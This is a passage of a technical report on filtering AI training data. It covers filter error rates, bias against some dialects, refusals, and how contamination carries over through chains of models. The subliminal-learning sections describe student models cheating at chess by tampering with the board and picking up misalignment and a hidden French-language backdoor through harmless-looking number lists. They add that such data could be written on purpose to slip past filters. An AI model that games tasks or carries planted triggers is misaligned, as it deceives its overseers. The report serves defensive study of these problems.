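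The accuracy of the remaining documents matters too. Mohri and colleagues analyse a simplified model that answers a question by relying on the training documents most similar to it. If a share *P* of those documents supports the right answer before filtering, the share afterwards is:

*P* / [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *R*]

Here *R* is the fraction of wrong documents the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right documents it keeps. For a filter designed to remove wrong documents, *R* would be (1 − *Se*)/*Sp*, the same multiplier that determines residual contamination. Filtering helps if *R* is below 1 and hurts if it is above 1.

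A safety filter removes documents for being dangerous, not for being wrong, so *R* could easily be above 1. Suppose that 90% of the documents relevant to a harmless question about viruses are accurate. Most of the accurate ones are scientific, and a word list removes 80% of them because of their technical terms. The inaccurate ones are mostly forum posts in everyday language, and the list removes only 40% of those. *R* is then 0.6/0.2, or 3. The model would have less text about viruses, and the accurate share of it would fall from 90% to 75%.

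The damage may be smaller in practice if wrong documents are rare. In a small search of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues found about 16 documents supporting the right answer to college biology questions for every one that contradicted it. At that ratio, an *R* of 3 would lower the share of accurate documents from 94% to 84%.

### When some groups lose more text than others

Epidemiologists use the term "differential misclassification" when a test's error rates differ between groups. A safety filter has this problem if, for example, it removes harmless text in one dialect more often than in another. If the first dialect is rare, the filter's overall specificity may hardly reflect the difference.

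The creators of the C4 dataset removed every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which a search engine had originally used to keep such words out of its suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model based on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. They found that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

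These rates imply that African American English fell from about 0.11% of the documents to 0.07%. If the list had removed only 6.2% of these documents, as it did for White-aligned English, the total removed would have fallen by just 0.04% of the corpus. A developer who looked only at the overall removal rate would not notice the problem.

A filter may remove more of one group's documents because they contain more of the material it is meant to remove, so a high removal rate doesn't establish a high false-positive rate. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They classed 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones as inoffensive or non-sexual, so the list's precision on these documents was about 78% and 64%. By comparison, only 31% of a larger sample of removed documents fell into groups that were mostly sexual, while other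 groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

A filter can have high precision and still remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose 1,000 documents mention the word "lesbian" and 400 of them are pornographic. If a filter removes all 400 along with 113 of the 600 harmless ones, its precision is 78%, but it has removed 19% of the harmless text. To detect differential misclassification, a developer needs the specificity for each group, which requires checking documents that the filter kept as well as those it removed.

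Later filters' removal rates differ less between groups, at least when researchers group text by the people it mentions instead of by its dialect. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier identified about 128,000 mentions of people per sample of Common Crawl. They sorted the mentions by gender and by whether the person was Western or post-colonial, a category that includes ethnic minorities in Western countries. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

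| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality: resembles Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
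| Quality: resembles pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters, which target harmful text, generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The gap was largest for profanity-check, which removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. Some of this was intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed was "pornographic actor".

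These filters removed so little that they had only a small effect on the corpus as a whole. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, and the C4 word list, which removed the most of the five filters, would lower that to 21.2%. The results cover only people known well enough to appear in Wikidata, a public database, so they may not hold for text about other people.

The two quality filters removed more mentions of men, but they were poor at removing harmful text. The stricter one kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the other filters had flagged, so the flagged share of the data rose by about a quarter. This may help explain why Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering made models produce more toxic text.

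Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't train models on the filtered data or measure how many of the removed mentions were harmless. However, the annotators in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* would have kept most of what such filters flagged.

### How uneven removal affects the model

Welbl and colleagues tested whether filtering harmed their models' ability to predict text about some groups more than others. Without filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss was higher for female actors. Without filtering, the loss was lower for sentences about Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans (3.46 versus 3.68), but filtering raised the loss more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group tested.

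The model was already worse at African American English before filtering. Its loss on tweets in this dialect was 5.53, compared with 4.77 for White-aligned English, so on average it gave the correct next token less than half as much probability. Filtering widened the gap, and since only 0.07% of C4 is in African American English, the model had few other examples to learn from.

Loss can understate such effects. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter applied to a model's output, instead of its training data, can raise the loss per token by at most:

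−ln(*ε*) / *n*

Here *n* is the text's length in tokens and *ε* is the lowest share of outputs that the filter accepts. A filter that blocked 99% of outputs about women could therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.05. The researchers warn that a small difference in loss may also hide a large bias when developers filter the training data.

A biased classifier can also distort the measurement of a filter's benefits. Welbl and colleagues had the model trained with the strictest filter write 25 continuations of each tweet in both dialects. Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters found little toxicity in either group and no clear difference between them. Perspective had also selected the training data, so the test shared the filter's bias.

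Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger effects with methods that make an existing model less toxic. They applied four such methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets mentioning minorities. With another method, the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 to as much as 400 at the strongest setting.

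None of the four methods filters pretraining data. The closest is fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, which damaged the writing less than the other three did. It was the only method that did not make the model's text less fluent, as judged by crowdworkers.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods depend on. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity. Pretraining filters trained on similar labels would be prone to the same errors, and a test based on such labels would not reveal them.

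### Recognising toxic text

Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising the kind of material the filter removes. Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier on their language model's internal activity. Its F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when they used the model trained with the strictest filter. That filter removed 78% of the corpus and weakened the model in general, so the drop may not be due to the lack of toxic examples.

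Rathi and Radford cite Longpre and colleagues, along with *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that models trained on less toxic data are worse at identifying toxic text. Li and colleagues argue that toxic training data gives a model a better internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later. Longpre and colleagues also found that removing the least toxic documents helped with certain tasks.

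A developer who wants a model to moderate online discussions may therefore have reason to keep some toxic text. The case for keeping weapons knowledge is weaker, because a model may be able to recognise and refuse a dangerous question without being able to answer it.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Rathi and Radford tested whether models that had learned little medicine could still learn to refuse medical questions. They compared document filtering with token removal, which hides medical tokens from the model, and with loss masking, in which the model reads those tokens but doesn't learn to predict them.

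The researchers fine-tuned chatbot versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests normally. They then tested the models on new examples of both, using Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals, and repeated the training three times.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

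Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes refusal easier to learn. Medicine is almost entirely unfamiliar to the model, so the model only has to learn to refuse unfamiliar text. But toxic text shares many words with harmless text, so a model can't recognise it by unfamiliarity alone.

This could also explain the poor result with document filtering. Many pages with some medical text passed that filter, so medicine remained partly familiar to the model. It also discarded the harmless text on the pages it removed, so some harmless text became less familiar. Familiarity would then be a poor guide to which requests the model should refuse.

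### Does unfamiliarity explain the refusals?

For further evidence, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The classifiers performed much worse for models trained with token filtering than for the unfiltered model. This would be expected if all of medicine were equally unfamiliar to the filtered models, but it could also happen if the models had learned little about either field. The test used models with only 61 million parameters, far smaller than those in the refusal experiment.

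Removing medical text increased refusals but loss masking did not, so the important difference may be whether the model has ever read medical text. Rathi and Radford describe the contrast as one between "trained" and "untrained" tokens, but neither method trains the model to predict medical tokens. If a lack of practice at predicting them were enough to increase refusals, loss masking should have done so too.

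The model trained with loss masking had little medical knowledge too. When asked how adults get botulism, it listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Yet it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. This also counts against the simpler explanation that a model refuses more readily when it has no good answer.

The results for document filtering are harder to reconcile with the unfamiliarity explanation. Classifiers built on the filtered models' internal activity could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as those built on the unfiltered model. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests. It could evidently tell the two kinds of request apart, so its earlier mistakes must have depended partly on the form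 of the refusal.

A more direct test would be to remove a harmless subject, such as chess, from the training data along with medicine, then train the model to refuse medical questions and ask it about chess. If it refused those questions too, this would be strong evidence that it was refusing because the subjects were unfamiliar.

If models refuse requests about unfamiliar subjects, a filter whose false positives include most harmless virology text could produce a model that knows little virology and also refuses to discuss it. Rathi and Radford's experiment can't rule this out, because they took their ordinary requests from a general collection after removing the medical questions. They did not separately test harmless questions on subjects close to medicine, such as biology or public health, where mistaken refusals would be most likely.

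## What happens when models also write the data or the labels?

Developers often use a large model to label a filter's training examples, and many also use models to write part of the data that other models train on. One model's mistakes can then spread to others. A small filter copies its labeller's errors. A trained model writes some harmful text, and whatever the filter misses goes into the next model's training data. Under some conditions, a model can pass on a bad trait through data that contains nothing harmful.

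### Errors inherited from the labeller

Labelling a whole corpus with a large model costs too much, so developers have it label a sample and train a small filter to reproduce its judgements. Let *L* be the share of items the labeller gets wrong, *D* the share on which the filter disagrees with the labeller, and *B* the share on which both happen. When every label is either "harmful" or "harmless", a filter that disagrees with a wrong label is right. Its error rate against the truth is therefore:

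error rate = *L* + *D* − 2*B*

Rathi and Radford's best token filter, for example, disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. If 5% of all the reference labels were wrong (an invented figure), the filter's true error rate would be 6% if it classified all the mislabelled tokens correctly, 16% if it classified none of them correctly, and about 15% if its disagreements were independent of the labelling errors.

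The effect on sensitivity can be larger. Take a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and a filter that reproduces 95% of its labels of each kind, whether or not they are right:

- True sensitivity: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%
- True specificity: 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1%

This filter appears to cut the odds of harm to about 5% of their original value when it is tested against the labels. It actually cuts them to about 15%, so it leaves nearly three times as much contamination as the test indicates.

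A filter can also be more accurate than its labeller if the labeller's mistakes are scattered. If the labeller wrongly passes one in five harmful documents of every kind, the other four are still labelled correctly, and the filter may learn to flag all five. But if the labeller passes every harmful forum post, the filter has no correctly labelled examples of those posts to learn from. A test scored against the same labeller would count the filter's corrections as errors and the harmful forum posts it misses as correct.

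Rathi and Radford tested whether a strong classifier could improve on a weak one's labels. They trained a weak classifier, built on a 13-million-parameter language model, on up to half of their labelled examples and used it to label the other half. They then trained a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model using only those new labels. They did this for both token and document classifiers. Judged by the original labels, the strong token classifier did better than the weak one, but the strong document classifier did consistently worse.

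One possible reason is that a document provides only one label for a document classifier but many for a token classifier, which gives correct labels more chances to outweigh a wrong one. Another experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole documents or sentences, and each token received the label of its document or sentence. Many ordinary words in medical documents were therefore labeled medical, but the same words also appeared in other documents with the correct label. Classifiers trained on these crude labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens, and they were still effective filters.

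The less favourable result matters more for current practice because most of the filters described so far judge documents or long chunks. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, learned partly from a large model's labels of whole web pages. However, the experiment that produced the less favourable result covered only one subject and one pair of model sizes.

The original labels also came from a chain of models. To label tokens, Rathi and Radford took features from a sparse autoencoder attached to Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified each description as medical or not. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label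 to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Requiring two features gave some protection against a single wrong description.

All of these labellers were far more capable than the models Rathi and Radford trained on the filtered data. The researchers point out that such labellers become harder to find as the trained model gets larger. The developer of the most capable model available has no better model to label its data.

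### From one model's outputs to the next model's data

When a trained model writes data for its successor, the filter screens that model's outputs instead of text from the web. The odds form from earlier in the report still applies:

odds of harm in the next training set = odds of harm in the model's outputs × (1 − *Se*)/*Sp*

The new training set then influences how often the next model produces harmful outputs, and the filter screens those outputs in turn. To track contamination through this chain, a developer needs the filter's multiplier and the model's dose-response curve.

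The image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues provide such a curve. The table combines their rates of unsafe outputs with a filter whose multiplier is 0.05, such as one with a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 90%. Its values are based on linear interpolation between the measured doses and on the assumption that each model learns only from its predecessor's filtered outputs.

| Model in the chain | Contamination, clean start | Unsafe outputs | Contamination, 9.6% start | Unsafe outputs |
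|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 16.6% | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 19.9% | 1.76% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 1.22% | 20.6% | 1.34% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 1.28% | 20.7% | 1.29% | 20.7% |

Contamination settles near 1.3% from either starting point. Training the first model on perfectly clean data makes no lasting difference, because that model still produces unsafe images and the filter misses some of them. Contamination stays near 1.3% because, at that level, the odds that an image is unsafe are about 20 times as high in a model's outputs as in its training data, and the filter reduces those odds by the same factor.

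Most of the 1.3% comes from unsafe images that the model would produce even after clean training. If contamination had no effect on outputs, the level would still be 0.99%. The quality of the filter affects the level much more than this feedback does. Contamination would settle at about 3% with the invented filter from the first section, whose multiplier is 0.105, and at about 0.2% with a multiplier of 0.01.

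The prompts matter even more. Nine tenths of the prompts in the image test were adversarial, and a developer who wanted ordinary training images would have little reason to use such prompts. With safe prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe at every dose. The same filter would then reduce contamination to about 0.05%, and it would stay there from one model to the next. Adversarial prompts are more relevant to safety training, where developers deliberately collect a model's answers to harmful requests.

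The calculation treats the filter's sensitivity as fixed, but filtering changes the mix of harmful items. Suppose a filter catches 99% of blatant items and 50% of subtle ones, and nine out of ten harmful items are blatant. Its overall sensitivity is 94%. Subtle items make up 85% of the harmful items that get through, and if the next model's harmful outputs have the same mix, the filter will catch only 57% of them. Each round would favour the kinds of harm that the filter misses. The developer might not notice, because the filter would have labelled every item in each training set as safe.

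Newer models may also produce more unsafe outputs to begin with. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 openly available image models released between late 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, and the trend doesn't show that training on other models' outputs contributed.

No published study appears to have run this chain with a safety filter. Friedrich and colleagues came closest to testing one link, because most of the images they filtered and trained on were generated by other models.

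### What repeated training does to a model

There is more research on what happens when models train repeatedly on model outputs without a safety filter. The best-known result is model collapse, in which outputs become less varied and less accurate over successive rounds. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, explain that common patterns become more common while rare ones disappear. They describe the training data in each round as a mixture:

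training data = (1 − *λ*) × human data + *λ* × model outputs

Collapse is inevitable when *λ* is 1, but keeping enough human data in every round can prevent it. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis, finding that models can keep improving as long as enough good original content keeps arriving.

The same mixture would dilute the contamination from the chain. If a fifth of the data came from a model and was 1.3% harmful, and the rest came from people and was 0.1% harmful, about 0.34% of the combined data would be harmful. Rare harmful patterns might also fade, as other rare patterns do, but nobody seems to have tested this.

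Some unwanted tendencies grow when a model is trained on its own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 biographies written by people. They then had it complete biographies from their opening words, trained it on those completions and repeated this five times. A score for social bias rose from 0.51 to 1.02, while perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6.

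The researchers conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of collapse appear. The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence for this, because they measured it on each round's training text, and text written by a model is easier for that model to predict. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, is a better check. After one round, the bias score had reached 0.65, while the MMLU score had barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. But by the fifth round MMLU had fallen to 32.1%, so the model was getting worse in other ways too.

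Bias also didn't always keep growing. When the researchers instead prompted the model with three complete biographies, a measure of the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 18.8 in two rounds, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model scored no better than chance on MMLU.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest research to a filtered chain. It studies a verifier, a person or model that accepts or rejects each generated example before the next round of training. The verifier screens for quality, not harm. In one experiment, the researchers trained a simple image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own outputs. The images degenerated without a verifier, but with one they became about as sharp as those from a generator trained on all 60,000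 digits in the collection.

Yi and colleagues also proved what happens in the long run for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number *y* from inputs *x* using a set of weights. The verifier has its own estimate of the weights, *θ*, and accepts an example if:

|*y* − *x* · *θ*| ≤ *r*|*x*| + *σ*

Here *r* controls how strict the verifier is, and *σ* allows for noise. After many rounds, the model's weights converge to *θ*, even if the correct weights are different. A stricter verifier changes how fast the weights converge, but not where they end up. The model may improve at first, because the verifier removes random errors, but it eventually takes on the verifier's bias.

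If this result carries over to safety filters, repeated filtering would make the model drift towards whatever the filter classifies as harmless, including harmful material it misses. The filter's mistakes would not average out. However, linear regression is far simpler than a language model, and the proof covers models that train only on accepted outputs. Adding fresh human data could counteract the filter's bias.

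*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes earlier work that determined how good an imperfect verifier has to be for a classification task, based on how often it accepts correct and incorrect labels. For a safety filter, the corresponding rates are the shares of harmless and harmful items it keeps, *Sp* and 1 − *Se*. The ratio of these rates determines contamination in the chain.

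### When the data contains nothing harmful

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026). In a typical experiment, the researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the required format, then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

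Cloud and colleagues found the effect with code and written reasoning as well as numbers. Harmful traits can also transfer, since student models picked up misalignment from misaligned teachers.

Even a content filter with perfect sensitivity and specificity would let the trait through. A list of numbers is harmless, so keeping it is correct. In the two-by-two table, every such list is a true negative, and residual contamination is zero. Someone could also deliberately write data that passes a filter and still changes the model trained on it.

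van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, checked whether a classifier could recognise the data in some other way. They trained one to distinguish the number lists of a teacher that loved pandas from those of an ordinary model. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random list from the first group above one from the second, was 0.53, and guessing would give 0.50. This was a simple classifier that judged lists one at a time, so a more powerful method, or one that compares whole datasets, might do better.

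### Why the two models need a common origin

The transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

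The idea behind the theorem is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let *Δ* be the small difference between their parameters, and let the matrix *J* describe how the outputs change when the parameters change slightly. The outputs then differ by about *JΔ*, and a training step of size *η* changes the student's parameters by:

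*η* *J*ᵀ*JΔ*

The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to *Δ*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*JΔ*, which equals |*JΔ*|² and so can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher. The text affects only *J*. If the two models come from different bases, *Δ* is no longer small, so the approximation fails and the student can match the teacher's outputs without moving towards its parameters.

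The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student's behaviour will change noticeably. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for how noticeable changes occur. A steering vector is a set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction, such as talking about cats. Blank and colleagues found that telling a teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector because this helps it predict them, and acquires the preference for cats as a side effect.

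They tested this on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they undid the change along the student's own vector after training, more than half of the preference disappeared. The mechanism also explains why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer the ones that a steering vector could make the original model prefer.

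On this account, traits don't pass between different base models because the same vector has different side effects in each. Adding a model's own vector reliably helped it predict text it had written under the influence of a trait, but helped less reliably with text from a different model. Blank and colleagues don't think the vector accounts for the whole effect, and they mainly studied traits that the researchers had given the teacher through instructions.

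### How general is the effect?

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal experiment and then tried other traits, tasks and models. Some effects were very large. After training on number lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B language model mentioned him in about 78% of its answers to preference questions, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's lists. Lists of chess moves also transmitted traits, but less strongly than numbers. In a few cases the effect reversed, and students of teachers that favoured elephants or dogs named those animals less often. Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with any trait.

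Subliminal learning may also depend on the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences in three models when they trained all the parameters, although students sometimes still learned the teacher's steering vector weakly.

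Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can weaken when the system prompt changes. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The original model named wolves in 8.9%. The effect could still be harmful, because a developer who tested the student with a different system prompt could overlook a trait that appears in normal use.

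These results suggest that subliminal learning is a smaller risk in pretraining, where developers normally train all of a model's parameters, than in fine-tuning with LoRA. It is unclear whether this holds for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating

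A preference for owls is a simple trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex ones, each time training the student on data whose content had nothing to do with the trait:

| Trait | Data the student learned from | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated requests | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
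| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number lists | – | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The French rule is a backdoor, and students never followed it when the prompt contained a male name or no name. Students in the chess experiment cheated by trying to win through tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on number lists from teachers without the tendency to cheat cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

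Part of this success came from giving students more information than text contains. In the French and chess experiments, students learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens, not just from the tokens it chose. When students saw only the chosen tokens, the French rule still transferred, reaching 17.0% before falling to 8.5%, but it took 50 times as much data. In another test, a student learned part of an arbitrary mathematical function from the probabilities, but only the answer format from the chosen tokens. Web pages and ordinary synthetic datasets contain only chosen tokens, so this kind of transfer is more of a concern when a developer trains one model on another's probabilities.

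The skills also show a limit of the steering-vector explanation. Dubiński and colleagues found a steering vector that predicted the function as well as the student did on familiar inputs. On inputs halfway between the familiar ones, the vector's accuracy fell much further than the student's, so the student had evidently learned something a single vector could not reproduce.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment in which the student wrote the text and a misaligned teacher only scored the student's tokens. The student still became misaligned, so removing teacher-written text from the data would not have prevented this.

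### Blocking the transfer

The simplest precaution is to have the data written by a model with a different base from the model being trained. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that this works in a letter-counting experiment. When they trained Nemotron, a model from another family, on the Qwen teacher's answers, it counted no better than a control (9.5% correct versus 9.3%), even though direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%. A developer that pretrains every model from scratch may get this protection automatically, but it is absent when a developer fine-tunes a base model on data written by an earlier version of the same model.

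Where the models do share a base, developers can change how the student trains. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions:

loss = ordinary training loss + *λ* × divergence from the original model

They keep *λ* at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then reduce it steadily to zero. Averaged over five models trained on number lists, the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With written solutions to maths problems, the average increase fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the models' improvement in maths fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. But Gemma still picked up about 4 points of the preference, and Llama lost 7 points of its improvement in maths. Paraphrasing the prompts in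 the data or freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

The penalty doesn't require the developer to know which trait the teacher has, but it also doesn't reveal the trait. Egan and colleagues try to find it. They have the teacher write datasets for several different tasks and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each. The changes needed for each task vary, while the change that carries the trait should be much the same every time. If *m* is the average change in the parameters and *S* is a matrix describing how the changes vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is:

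*S*⁻¹*m*

This method gives the most weight to changes that are consistent across datasets. Exaggerating the resulting direction revealed the teacher's favourite animal, because models brought it up in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference for that animal with almost no loss of task performance.

The method always produces some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to examine what that direction does. The method also needs several datasets from the same teacher. Egan and colleagues tested it on animal preferences, which are easy to recognise once exaggerated. A tendency that appears only in rare situations, like the French backdoor, could be much harder to spot. Xie and Hu add that researchers have not yet established whether subliminal traits persist when each student becomes the teacher of the next.

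## Where should the threshold be set, and can training tolerate errors?

Lowering a filter's threshold removes more target material but also more harmless text, so the best threshold depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Some training methods reduce the damage from missed documents, which allows a higher threshold.

### The cost rule

Suppose a classifier's score is the true probability *q* that a document is target material. Let *C_FN* be the cost of a false negative and *C_FP* the cost of a false positive. If the filter keeps the document, the expected cost is *q* × *C_FN*. If the filter removes it, the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *C_FP*. Removing the document is therefore cheaper when:

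*q* > *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN*)

If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, the best threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is 1%. Among documents that score exactly 1%, the filter then removes 99 harmless ones for each target document. Its overall precision is higher because most of the documents it removes score above 1%.

Medicine involves the same choice, which Bentley and colleagues describe as how many false positives doctors and policymakers will tolerate to find one more true case. One of the tuberculosis tests they compared, T-SPOT.TB, counts spots in a blood sample. In 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration raised the test's cutoff for a positive result from six spots to eight, giving up some sensitivity for higher specificity because tuberculosis is relatively rare in the United States.

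The cost rule leads to the same decision. Where infection is rarer, a given number of spots means a lower probability of infection, so the cutoff has to rise to keep the probability at the cutoff the same. A classifier's scores need a similar correction if target material is rarer in the corpus than in the classifier's training examples. If only prevalence differs:

odds on the corpus = odds implied by the score × (odds of harm in the corpus / odds of harm in the training examples)

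### The thresholds in Deep Ignorance

The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* removed annealing documents that scored above 0.0105. If its scores were true probabilities, this threshold would be right for a developer who considered one miss as bad as 94 false positives (0.9895/0.0105). The version that also used the classifier on the pretraining data had a threshold of 0.5, which would be right if the two mistakes were equally bad.

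O'Brien and colleagues did not derive either number by weighing how bad each kind of error would be. They chose 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing data, and deliberately did little tuning to avoid overfitting the filter to their test data. The low threshold does match their stated aim of removing too much rather than too little, though.

The scores are probably not true probabilities for the corpus. About 34% of the classifier's training examples were target material, compared with an estimated 11.4% of the web pages that the word list flagged. Correcting for this difference divides the odds by about four:

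| Threshold | False positives as bad as one miss, taking scores at face value | After correcting for prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0105 | 94 | about 380 |
| 0.5 | 1 | about 4 |

The corrected figures are rough, because half of the annealing data came from papers, encyclopedia articles and other sources in which the share of target material may differ. The classifier could also be overconfident or underconfident. A developer could check this by labelling documents that score close to 0.0105. If the scores are accurate, about one in 95 of those documents should be target material.

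The filter also applies the threshold to each chunk of a long document separately. Suppose a document has ten chunks that each have a 1% chance of containing target material. If the chunks are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one does, but the filter keeps the document because no chunk's score exceeds the threshold of 0.0105.

### When the cost of a miss changes

The cost rule assumes that each miss does the same damage however many others there are. This is true only if the dose-response curve is a straight line. If it bends, the developer should replace *C_FN* with the extra damage from one more missed document at the current level of contamination.

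If damage is proportional to *d*^*a*, where *d* is residual contamination, then each additional miss adds damage proportional to *d*^(*a* − 1). The table shows what happens when a better filter cuts contamination tenfold from a point where one miss is as bad as 94 false positives. The exponents 0.67 and 1.5 are the examples given earlier for corrupted training data.

| Exponent *a* | False positives as bad as one miss | Best threshold |
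|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.67 | 201 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 94 | 1.05% |
| 1.5 | 30 | 3.3% |

If the exponent is above 1, stricter filtering becomes less worthwhile as the data gets cleaner, so there is a natural stopping point. But if it is below 1, stricter filtering becomes more worthwhile, so very strict filtering and almost no filtering could both be better than a moderate threshold.

Some false positives also do more harm than others, so a developer could set a higher threshold for removing text that would be hard to replace, such as documents in a rare dialect.

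### Why maximising F1 gives a different threshold

Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × target documents flagged / (all documents flagged + all target documents)

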